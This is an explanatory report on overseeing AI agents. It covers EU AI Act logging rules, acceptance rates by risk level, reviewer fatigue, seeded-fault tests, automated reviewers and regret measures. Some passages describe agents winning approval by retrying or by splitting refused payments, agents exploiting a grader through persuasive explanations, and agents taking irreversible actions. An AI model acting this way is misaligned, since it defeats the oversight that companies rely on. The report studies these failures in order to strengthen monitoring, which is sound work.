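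*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or be substantially modified, monitoring it after it goes on the market, or monitoring its operation in use.

Article 19 of the Act, in the text published by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties apply only to logs the organisation controls. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may not be enough, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.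 Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of deployers' duty to keep logs.

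Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. An agent's developers may replace its model several times a year, and it isn't obvious which replacements would count as a significant change.

### The draft standard on AI logging

The Digital Omnibus gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. One of these is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had reached the final draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. Smith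 explains that a company that follows the European standards can be presumed to comply with the Act.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), by a German technical association, summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. That draft calls for logging during routine operation, during automated monitoring, and when people intervene. Logs should include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Most of the listed details concern errors, such as error codes, retries and how the system recovered. Those details wouldn't help with the payment to Harrow, which involved no errors, although the clerk's approval might have counted as a human intervention. The draft also calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. It includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed format.

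### What the rules leave open for agents

The payments agent would probably fall outside these duties, because paying suppliers isn't among the uses in Annex III. An agent that sorts job applications would fall within them, but the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

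The logging provisions in Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't mention reasoning text, permissions, the state of a system before and after an action, or links between agents. They also don't require hash chains, append-only storage or any other protection against later edits. The Digital Omnibus names agentic AI, but in a list of categories for the bodies that assess AI systems.

The rule that an organisation need only keep logs under its control is harder to apply to agents than to a single program. An employer's recruitment agent might use the employer's own harness, another company's model and a third company's job board, each holding part of the record. If the model company has agreed to zero retention, it has no log to keep. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider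 needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to obtain the missing logs, but the article doesn't specify which logs to ask for.

The Act also doesn't specify when the six months begin. If they run from each entry, the first entries from an agent's four-month task could be deleted two months after the task ends.

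## Measuring how often proposed actions are accepted, by risk level

A company with trustworthy records can calculate its agent's acceptance rate, the share of proposed actions that reviewers allow. A single rate for all actions is easy to misread, because thousands of approvals to open an invoice are no evidence that the agent makes good payments. The company therefore needs to sort proposals by risk level and calculate a rate for each.

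### Assigning the levels

The hypothetical company already considers severity and reversibility. It also helps to ask how far an action's effects reach, whether the agent clearly has permission to take the action, and whether the action changes anyone's permissions.

Severity depends on an action's details as well as its type. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, contrasts a $500 transfer with a $500,000 one. Assigning one risk level to the whole payment tool would hide this difference.

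Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action: someone recorded the complete earlier state, whoever is responsible can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Correcting a supplier's address usually meets all three, but a payment doesn't, because the company needs the supplier's help to get the money back. Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity because an action can do serious harm before anyone undoes it.

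Reach and permission matter most for actions that look minor. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agents' actions, asks whether an effect stays within the user's own objects or reaches other people or shared systems, and whether the action gives someone standing access. Lifting the hold on Harrow looked minor too. After that incident, the company might use these levels:

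| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Reach | Permission | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Slight | Nothing to restore | Agent only | Clear | Low |
| Correct an address | Moderate | Clerk can restore it | One record | Clear | Medium |
| Lift a hold | Large | Hold yes, payments no | Other payment software | Unclear | High |
| Pay an invoice | Large | Needs the supplier's help | Supplier and bank | Clear up to £10,000 | High |

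The worst answer in an action's row sets its risk level. If the company averaged the answers, an irreversible action could be rated medium risk because the agent clearly had permission to take it.

People may still disagree about individual actions. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools, and Sufi reviewed a sample. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. He accepted most of these ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so the comparison doesn't measure the draft's accuracy. But some differences came from questions that a company would also have to settle, such as whether an outsider seeing the change should affect its class.

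The right risk level for an action can also depend on what the agent did earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule on recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent has read data, the rule raises the level of any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have requested approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing. It added only nine requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional attack actions it flagged depended on treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not extend to other kinds of attack.

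### Setting the level before the outcome

The company should assign the risk level before the reviewer decides and before anyone knows the consequences. In an invented example, reviewers accept 140 of 200 high-risk proposals (70%) and 1,620 of 1,800 medium-risk ones (90%). Later, 40 of the accepted medium-risk actions cause trouble, and someone moves them to high risk. The high-risk acceptance rate rises to 180 of 240 (75%), although no reviewer has changed a decision. If someone instead moves 40 refused medium-risk proposals because the refusals made them look dangerous, the high-risk rate falls to 140 of 240 (58%).

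Relabelling actions after the outcome also makes the levels useless as a warning. If every action that goes wrong is relabelled high risk, the medium level will always show no failures, and the company will never learn that it rated an action's risk too low. When the company changes its list, it can recalculate earlier months under the new rules, using only what it knew when the agent made each proposal, and should report those figures next to the originals.

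### What to count

For each risk level, the acceptance rate is

proposals the reviewer allowed ÷ proposals the reviewer decided on

The denominator of the acceptance rate excludes actions that never reached a reviewer. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what the agent can affect. The other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The acceptance rate is 713/720, or 99.0%. Dividing the 9,993 actions that went ahead by all 10,000 would give 99.9% and make denials look about 14 times rarer. OpenAI explains that there is nothing to review if a user sets Codex's approval policy to "never", so a session with that setting has no acceptance rate.

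Auto-approved actions need to be counted separately because nobody reviewed them individually. Suppose the payments agent makes 10,000 proposals and clerks accept 9,600, or 96%. If the company then auto-approves all 8,000 low-risk proposals and counts them as accepted, the rate rises to 97.6%, even though the agent and the clerks behave as before. If it leaves them out, the rate falls to 88%, because clerks accepted 1,760 of the 2,000 proposals they still saw. A company that changes this setting without separating the counts could wrongly conclude that the agent's work had improved or worsened.

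A clerk may also correct a proposal before approving it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AWS product that lets a person change an action's details before it runs. If clerks corrected the amount or account in 26 of the 140 accepted high-risk proposals, only 114 of the 200 went ahead as proposed. Counting the corrected proposals as ordinary approvals would credit the agent with the clerks' work and give an acceptance rate of 70% instead of 57%.

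When someone stops an agent partway through its work, the interruption may not concern any particular proposal, so it makes more sense to measure interruptions per run or per turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

Repeated requests also distort the acceptance rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the payments agent proposes the same payment three times and a clerk allows the third, the rate is 33% per request but 100% per intended payment. Linking each new attempt to the refused one lets a reviewer calculate both rates and see how often agents get approval by trying again.

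### Two months with a changing mix

In the agent's first two months, the company had clerks accept or reject every action the agent proposed, even reading an invoice. Many suppliers were due for payment in the first month. Fewer were due in the second month, and the agent spent more of its time reading old invoices. The figures are invented.

| Risk level | Month one: proposed | Accepted | Rate | Month two: proposed | Accepted | Rate |
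|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 7,840 | 98% | 9,500 | 9,272 | 97.6% |
| Medium | 1,800 | 1,620 | 90% | 450 | 396 | 88% |
| High | 200 | 140 | 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96.0% | 10,000 | 9,698 | 97.0% |

The acceptance rate fell at every risk level, but the overall rate rose. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall rate is an average of the three levels' rates, weighted by each level's share of proposals. Low-risk proposals, which clerks nearly always accept, grew from 80% to 95% of all proposals and raised the average.

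To remove the effect of the mix, the company can apply month one's shares to month two's rates:

0.80 × 97.6% + 0.18 × 88% + 0.02 × 60% = 95.1%

If the mix had not changed, the total would have fallen by 0.9 percentage points. The change in mix added 1.9 points, so the total rose by 1.0.

The company should also check whether the changes could be due to chance. With 50 high-risk proposals in month two, an acceptance rate of 60% is compatible with a long-run rate from about 46% to 72%. None of the three falls is large enough to rule out chance with the usual 95% test. The rise in the total passes that test easily, but it is the most misleading figure in the table. The real uncertainty is greater because these calculations assume that proposals are independent, while proposals from the same run often share the same mistake.

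### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of real interactions to study how much freedom people give agents. Some come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Others come from its public API, through which customers connect their own software to the models. Anthropic can't reliably group API requests into sessions, so it analysed 998,481 randomly selected tool calls individually. Because privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting the data themselves, Claude classified the calls and also scored each one's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

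Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets both increases as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something needs correcting.

That may be right, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so people may have been slow to choose the setting they preferred. People who like working with auto-approval may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions. An interruption also doesn't always mean that the agent did something wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or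 corrections 32% of the time, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time, and because they already had enough help to continue alone 7% of the time.

In the API data, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. That second share was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for the simplest. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so these shares are upper limits.

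Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but in a sample of this size that would still be about 8,000 actions. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, which Anthropic couldn't always distinguish from real use.

The study covers one provider's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls. Agents that take many steps are overrepresented because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents. The main article gives no acceptance rates by risk level, so readers can't tell from it whether people are stricter about irreversible actions than about harmless ones.

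### What a high acceptance rate can hide

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither breaks the figure down by risk level, so the difference could come from a change in the mix of risk levels, like the one in the table. The proposals may also have improved, or users may have become less careful.

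Two teams of reviewers can have the same acceptance rate even when one lets through many more faulty actions. In an invented example, two teams of clerks each accept 97% of an agent's proposals. In the first team, 3% of the proposals are faulty and the clerks refuse all of them. In the second, 20% are faulty but the clerks catch only 15% of those, so they also refuse 3% of all proposals. The faulty actions they accept make up 17% of all proposals.

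The second pattern can result from approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved auto-approval, which some users had turned on so they wouldn't have to answer hundreds of prompts per session, and 31 involved prompts that gave too little information to judge, with some reports involving both.

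Asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with a reviewer who carefully reads five requests and another who approves a malicious action after hundreds of routine ones. The hypothetical company's clerks made 10,000 decisions a month, or about 450 per working day. If the company had stopped asking them about low-risk actions, they would have had about 90 a day in the first month.

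Still, a reviewer may miss one bad payment among 90 routine requests. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target that appeared in either half of the trials or 1% of them. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security officers. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

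Clerks reading payment requests, like people searching X-rays, go through long stretches in which the right answer is nearly always the same, so they are probably affected too. The tasks do differ, since a clerk usually has a few lines of text to read and may know the supplier.

### Seeded faults and blind second review

To check whether reviewers are paying attention, the company can insert proposals it knows are faulty and count how many the reviewers reject. For example, it might show a clerk a request to pay a familiar supplier into an account that doesn't match the one on record. The harness must discard the request even if the clerk approves it, and the company should leave it out of the ordinary acceptance rate.

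In a similar experiment, described in its August article, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late rates come from different people, but the drop fits the other evidence on fatigue.

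The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences than ordinary users would. Anthropic was also using the results to justify moving users to automated approval. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half.

With the catch rate, the company can estimate how many real proposals are faulty. Let b be the share of proposals that are faulty, c the share of faulty proposals that reviewers refuse, and f the share of sound proposals that they refuse by mistake. The overall refusal rate is then

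r = bc + (1 − b)f, which gives b = (r − f) / (c − f)

The second team of clerks refuses 3% of all proposals and 15% of bad ones. This means that 20% of proposals are bad if the team refuses no sound ones, or about 14% if it refuses 1% of sound ones.

The formula works only if the seeded faults are about as hard to notice as the real ones and reviewers treat both alike. Applying it to Anthropic's figures, a 3% refusal rate among real users and a 13.6% catch rate among testers, gives the implausible result that 22% of Claude Code's requests are dangerous. Users refuse requests for many reasons other than danger, and the two rates come from different people doing different work.

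A small number of tests also gives an imprecise catch rate. If clerks catch 15 of 20 seeded faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. More tests would narrow the range, but they would also make faults more common, and the vigilance research suggests that people then find them more easily. The tests could therefore make clerks more alert than they normally are and raise the measured catch rate.

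The tests could be useful simply for keeping people alert, but the evidence is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan.

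In a blind second review, another person decides on the same proposal without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Unlike seeding, this uses real proposals. Suppose a second clerk checks a random 150 of the 1,620 medium-risk proposals accepted in month one and would have refused 12 of them, or 8%. That suggests about 130 doubtful medium-risk approvals that month. The sample should also include refused proposals, both to find sound ones that the first clerk turned down and to keep the second clerk from guessing the first decision.

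Two clerks can both wrongly approve the payment to Harrow if neither one's screen shows that the agent has just lifted a hold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends judging past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The company could give some second reviewers only the original screen and others the full transcript. Faults that second reviewers catch from the screen alone suggest that the first clerk was inattentive, while faults that only the transcript reveals suggest that the screen needs improvement.

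A better review interface won't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### When software does the reviewing

An automated reviewer's acceptance rate is as ambiguous as a person's, even though software doesn't get tired. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a small AI model to review some of its agent's actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. These figures have different denominators, since a chat can contain many reviewed actions or none. A block also doesn't always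 interrupt the user, because the agent first gets an explanation and can try a safer approach.

Cursor's figures are self-reported. Only a small share of actions go to the reviewing model, because fixed lists of allowed commands and sandboxing cover many of them. Gomes and McPeak describe tests with both ordinary and deliberately dangerous actions but don't report how many dangerous ones got through. Without that number, a 96% acceptance rate among reviewed actions could mean either that the agent mostly proposes safe actions or that the reviewer is lenient.

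Anthropic publishes error rates for auto mode, its automated reviewer for Claude Code. Auto mode allows read-only tools and edits inside the user's project without further review, and sends most other actions to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

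Auto mode did much better than the testers in the later experiment, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode stops obvious dangers better than inattentive people do, but not that it does better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

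### When the rate becomes a target

A manager who had set the payments agent a target of 97% overall acceptance would have considered month two a success, even though the rate fell at every risk level. If clerks' bonuses also depended on the target, they could meet it by approving actions they would otherwise have refused, leaving the company less protected.

Changing how the agent divides its work can have the same effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that clerks refuse 10 large payments in month two. The agent resubmits each one as five smaller payments, and the clerks approve them all. The high-risk rate rises from 60% (30 out of 50) to 80% (80 out of 100), and the company has now sent all the money in the 10 refused payments. As with other repeated requests, the fix is to link the smaller payments to the refused one and judge them together.

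Training an agent to win approvals is risky, because it can win them with persuasive explanations instead of sound proposals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that training a model against a grader's signal encourages behaviour that exploits the grader's weaknesses, and recommends keeping safety monitors' scores out of the agent's training. Auto mode limits a related problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Human reviewers usually need some explanation, but the company can show it after the facts of the action.

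A minimum refusal rate would be no better, since clerks could meet it by refusing harmless requests. The catch rate for seeded faults also loses its value if clerks learn to recognize the seeded requests, so the company needs to keep changing them.

The acceptance rate is more useful for deciding what to investigate. A fall from 70% to 60% at the high risk level would justify reading the 20 refused proposals from month two, even though the fall could be due to chance. A sudden rise would justify more seeded tests and second reviews. The rate measures only what reviewers decided at the time, so separate evidence is needed to judge whether the accepted actions turned out well.

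## Defining regret for an agent's decision

An acceptance rate counts what reviewers allowed. Regret compares the result of an action with the result of some other choice, called the comparator:

regret = value of the comparator − value of the action taken

Regret is the value of a comparator minus the value of the agent's choice, so a positive figure means the comparator would have been better. Writers on regret mostly agree on this subtraction, but they use different comparators and differ on whether to judge a choice by what happened or by what could be known beforehand.

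### Regret in decision theory

Suppose the payments agent receives a $12,000 invoice from an American supplier. If it pays now and the invoice is genuine, the company earns a $240 discount. The $12,000 doesn't count as a loss in that case, because the company owes it. If the invoice is fraudulent, the company loses the $12,000. If the agent asks a clerk first, her time costs $30, but she catches any fraud and the company keeps the discount on a genuine invoice. If the agent leaves the invoice unpaid, the company gains and loses nothing. These figures are invented.

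| Choice | If genuine | If fraudulent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | +$240 | −$12,000 | $12,000 |
| Ask a clerk | +$210 | −$30 | $30 |
| Leave unpaid | $0 | $0 | $240 |

The last column uses minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Each choice's regret is measured against the best choice in each situation, and the rule is to pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Here, that choice is asking. Minimax, an older and more pessimistic rule, is based only on the worst result of each choice. Under minimax, the agent would leave every invoice unpaid, since both other choices can lose money.

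Savage's rule needs no probabilities. That helps when nobody can estimate the chance of fraud, but it wastes money when the chance is known to be tiny. The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the agent could also report the supplier to the police, which gains $1,000 if the invoice is fraudulent and costs $1,000 in goodwill if it is genuine. The largest regret is now $1,030 for asking, $1,000 for leaving the invoice unpaid and $1,240 for reporting the supplier. Adding the option to report has changed the result from asking to leaving the invoice unpaid, even though reporting has a larger maximum regret than either. A reviewer who lists options the agent never had can therefore get the wrong answer.

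Regret theory, which Bell and, separately, Loomes and Sugden published in 1982, describes how people actually choose. In the theory, as Baron and Hershey explain in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), people compare the outcome they anticipate with the one they would give up. Someone who doesn't buy a stock will regret it if the price rises, and expecting that regret is a reason to buy. Similarly, a clerk who expects to regret missing an error might check every invoice, even when the checks cost more than they save.

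### Regret over many decisions

Online learning is the study of programs that make repeated decisions and learn from the results as they go. Its usual measure is regret against the best fixed action:

R = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

Here aₜ is the action taken in round t, and ℓₜ(a) is the loss that action a would have caused in that round. The second term is the lowest total loss the program could have had by taking the same action in every round.

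Suppose the agent immediately pays 100 invoices like the one above, and 5 are fraudulent. The company earns $22,800 in discounts and loses $60,000, a net loss of $37,200. Asking every time would have gained $19,800, the most of the three fixed actions, so the regret is $57,000.

Computer scientists call a program "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as the rounds continue. Such a program can make large mistakes early on, as long as it learns from them. Dynamic regret is a stricter measure that compares the program with the best action in each round. For the 100 invoices, the best actions were to pay the 95 genuine ones and refuse the 5 frauds. That would have earned $22,800, so the dynamic regret is $60,000. The agent could have earned that much only by knowing which invoices were fraudulent.

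### When actions change what comes later

In the formula above, the loss in each round doesn't depend on earlier actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, examine what happens when it does. Standard regret then compares each action with an alternative but leaves all the earlier actions as they were:

standard regret = max over y of Σₜ [fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

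The x's are the actions taken, the y's are an alternative sequence, and fₜ is the loss in round t. Policy regret instead gives the alternative sequence its own consequences:

policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y₁, …, yₜ)

If the program chooses at random, both formulas use expected losses.

Arora and colleagues give an example in which standard regret and policy regret differ widely. A program that makes a particular first move loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does next, while a program that starts differently loses nothing. After the bad start, every alternative in each later round is equally bad, so standard regret is zero, but policy regret grows by 1 every round.

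The payment to Harrow Packaging is similar. Lifting the hold at step 18 cost nothing at that moment. At step 19, the agent could have asked the finance manager or left the invoice unpaid, but the other software would still have paid the disputed £9,600 because the hold was already off. Standard regret compares the agent's choice with those alternatives, so it includes none of that loss. Policy regret compares the whole run with one in which the agent asked before lifting the hold. If the manager would have kept the hold, policy regret includes the full £9,600, less the cost of asking.

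Policy regret therefore suits an agent whose actions alter its surroundings. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts. Arora and colleagues also point out that a program can keep its standard regret low by making its alternatives worse. For example, a purchasing agent that cancelled every contract but one would have low standard regret on its later purchases, because it would have nowhere else to buy.

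Policy regret is harder to calculate because someone has to work out how suppliers, staff and other software would have reacted to actions the agent never took. It is also harder to guarantee. Arora and colleagues prove that no program can guarantee low policy regret if its surroundings can react to all of its past actions. They do obtain a guarantee for cases where an action's effects disappear after a fixed number of rounds. Their method repeats each action long enough for the effects of earlier ones to fade. This guarantee doesn't cover actions with lasting effects, such as sending money to a thief.

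*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies policy regret to language-model agents that save lessons from earlier tasks. The comparator is a complete procedure with its own history and a limited budget, and it can't use a lesson merely because the real agent saved it. The results are proofs that hold under stated conditions, not measurements of a deployed agent.

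### Experiments with language models

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on repeated choices. Each round, they showed the model the loss from every action in earlier rounds and asked it to choose again. The losses varied at random, followed a trend or moved in cycles. In most cases, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard no-regret algorithms.

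The researchers also found simple cases where GPT-4 failed. In one, they waited for GPT-4 to choose, then assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and zero to the other. Over 20 repetitions, they couldn't rule out that regret was growing in proportion to the number of rounds, which would mean the model wasn't improving.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. The main tests were also easier than an agent's work in one respect, because the models were told how the actions they didn't choose would have turned out. The payments agent seldom gets this information, so a company usually has to estimate regret from incomplete records.

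*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 27B, a small model from Google, reasoned correctly about a task 87% of the time. But in 58% of those cases, it chose the best-looking action it had already tried instead of the one its reasoning supported. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, lowered regret in two smaller versions of the model. In July 2026, Park and Ozdaglar wrote in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* that models without special training still struggled with simple repeated decisions. However, the studies they cite for this are from 2024 and 2025, which makes them weak evidence about the newest models.

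Park and Ozdaglar also study swap regret, which measures how much a program would have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. For the payments agent, one such replacement could be asking a clerk every time it had paid immediately, with its other decisions unchanged.

### Choosing the comparator

The regret from paying the $12,000 invoice immediately depends on the comparator:

| Comparator | If genuine | If fraudulent | Expected, 5% chance of fraud | Expected, 0.1% chance |
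|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice in hindsight | $0 | $12,000 | $600 | $12 |
| Asking a clerk | −$30 | $11,970 | $570 | −$18 |
| Leaving it unpaid | −$240 | $12,000 | $372 | −$228 |

The best choice in hindsight is a demanding standard for judging a decision. At a 0.1% chance of fraud, paying is the best of the three choices, but its expected regret is still $12. That is the most the company should spend on finding out whether the invoice is genuine.

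Asking a person is often more realistic, because the agent could have done it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the total reward a mentor would earn minus the total the agent earns, when both start in the same situation. Some other definitions instead compare the two only from the situation the agent has reached, so an agent that causes an irreparable disaster counts as successful if it does as well as possible afterwards. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

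This comparator also has to allow for human mistakes. If the clerk catches only half of all frauds, the expected regret at a 5% chance of fraud falls from $570 to $270. Asking also produces information that helps with later decisions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) tested a program that received feedback only when it handed a problem to an expert. An early run of good luck could lead the program to stop asking for help, and it then received no feedback to correct that mistake. Runs with fewer requests for help ended with more regret, and in one setting the final regret ranged from 11 to 10,658.

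Doing nothing is a natural comparator for irreversible actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that cancelled a customer's flight before checking for a suitable replacement, found none, and left the customer with no reservation. Doing nothing would have been better, and so would asking, but only if the agents had asked before cancelling. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that handing over to someone else is most useful before an irreversible step. A reviewer who uses asking as the comparator should therefore specify when the agent would have asked.

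A fourth comparator is what an informed principal would have endorsed, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for, if they had known the relevant facts available at the time. The clerk approved the payment to Harrow, but a finance manager who had seen the lifted hold might have refused it. This comparator can include wishes that have no monetary value, such as staying on good terms with a small supplier. Its weakness is that the reviewer has to imagine the principal's answer or ask a manager who now knows the outcome.

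### Expected and realised regret

Realised regret uses what happened. Expected regret uses what could be known when the agent made the decision. With a 5% chance that the $12,000 invoice is fraudulent, the two main choices are worth:

- Pay now: 0.95 × $240 − 0.05 × $12,000 = −$372
- Ask a clerk: 0.95 × $240 − $30 = $198

The expected regret of paying is $570. But the invoice is genuine 95% of the time, and in those cases paying causes no loss and looks $30 better than asking. A reviewer who checks only results will therefore usually approve of a bad decision.

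At a 0.1% chance of fraud, paying is worth about $228 and asking about $210, so paying is better by $18. If the invoice turns out to be fraudulent, the realised regret is still $11,970. Over 1,000 such invoices, including one fraud, a company that always pays immediately finishes $18,000 ahead of one that always asks.

Asking is the better choice when the chance of fraud is above 0.25%, because the expected fraud loss is then greater than the $30 cost of asking. The reviewer therefore needs to decide only whether the chance was above 0.25%. She should use what the agent could reasonably have found out as well as what it knew, because otherwise an agent could avoid regret by not checking. For example, if an email that morning had asked the company to change the supplier's bank account, the chance of fraud was higher whether or not the agent opened the email.

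Downstream regret is regret that shows only after someone has accepted the action and its consequences have had time to appear. The loss from the Harrow run became apparent only after 16 days, so a figure for realised regret should include the date it was measured.

### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. In one of their experiments, 40 people rated someone's decision to take an 80% chance of winning $300 instead of a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the same decision 7.5 on average after a win and −6.5 after a loss.

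Knowing about the bias may not prevent it. In another experiment, which had only 20 participants, the researchers asked eight of them whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings had shown the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that experiment with 692 people online and also found that outcomes affected their judgments.

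Baron and Hershey don't claim that outcomes are irrelevant. A bad result can suggest that the decision-maker knew about a danger and ignored it. Results can also help correct the probabilities used for later decisions. If each invoice has a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, a batch of 1,000 should contain one fraud on average, and only about 4 in 1,000 such batches would contain five or more.

To limit the bias, a reviewer could estimate the chance of fraud and judge the agent's decision before she learns the outcome. She should also look at decisions that turned out well. If the company reviewed only losses, it would miss 19 out of 20 bad decisions to pay when the chance of fraud was 5%.

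### Feelings of regret

A user can feel no regret about a loss he hasn't noticed, or regret an action that was a good decision. For example, a clerk who approves the one fraudulent invoice in 1,000 may feel terrible, even though approving it was the right policy.

Statements of regret also don't establish that the AI caused the harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, counts regret only if the user connects it to having acted on the AI's guidance. According to its instructions, a remark such as "I'm so stupid" may be about an older habit that the user is discussing with the AI. Complaints are useful for deciding which runs to review, but they can't replace a comparison of outcomes.

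### Definitions proposed for deployed agents

No definition of regret is standard for deployed agents. Research published in 2025 and 2026 uses the word for quite different things.

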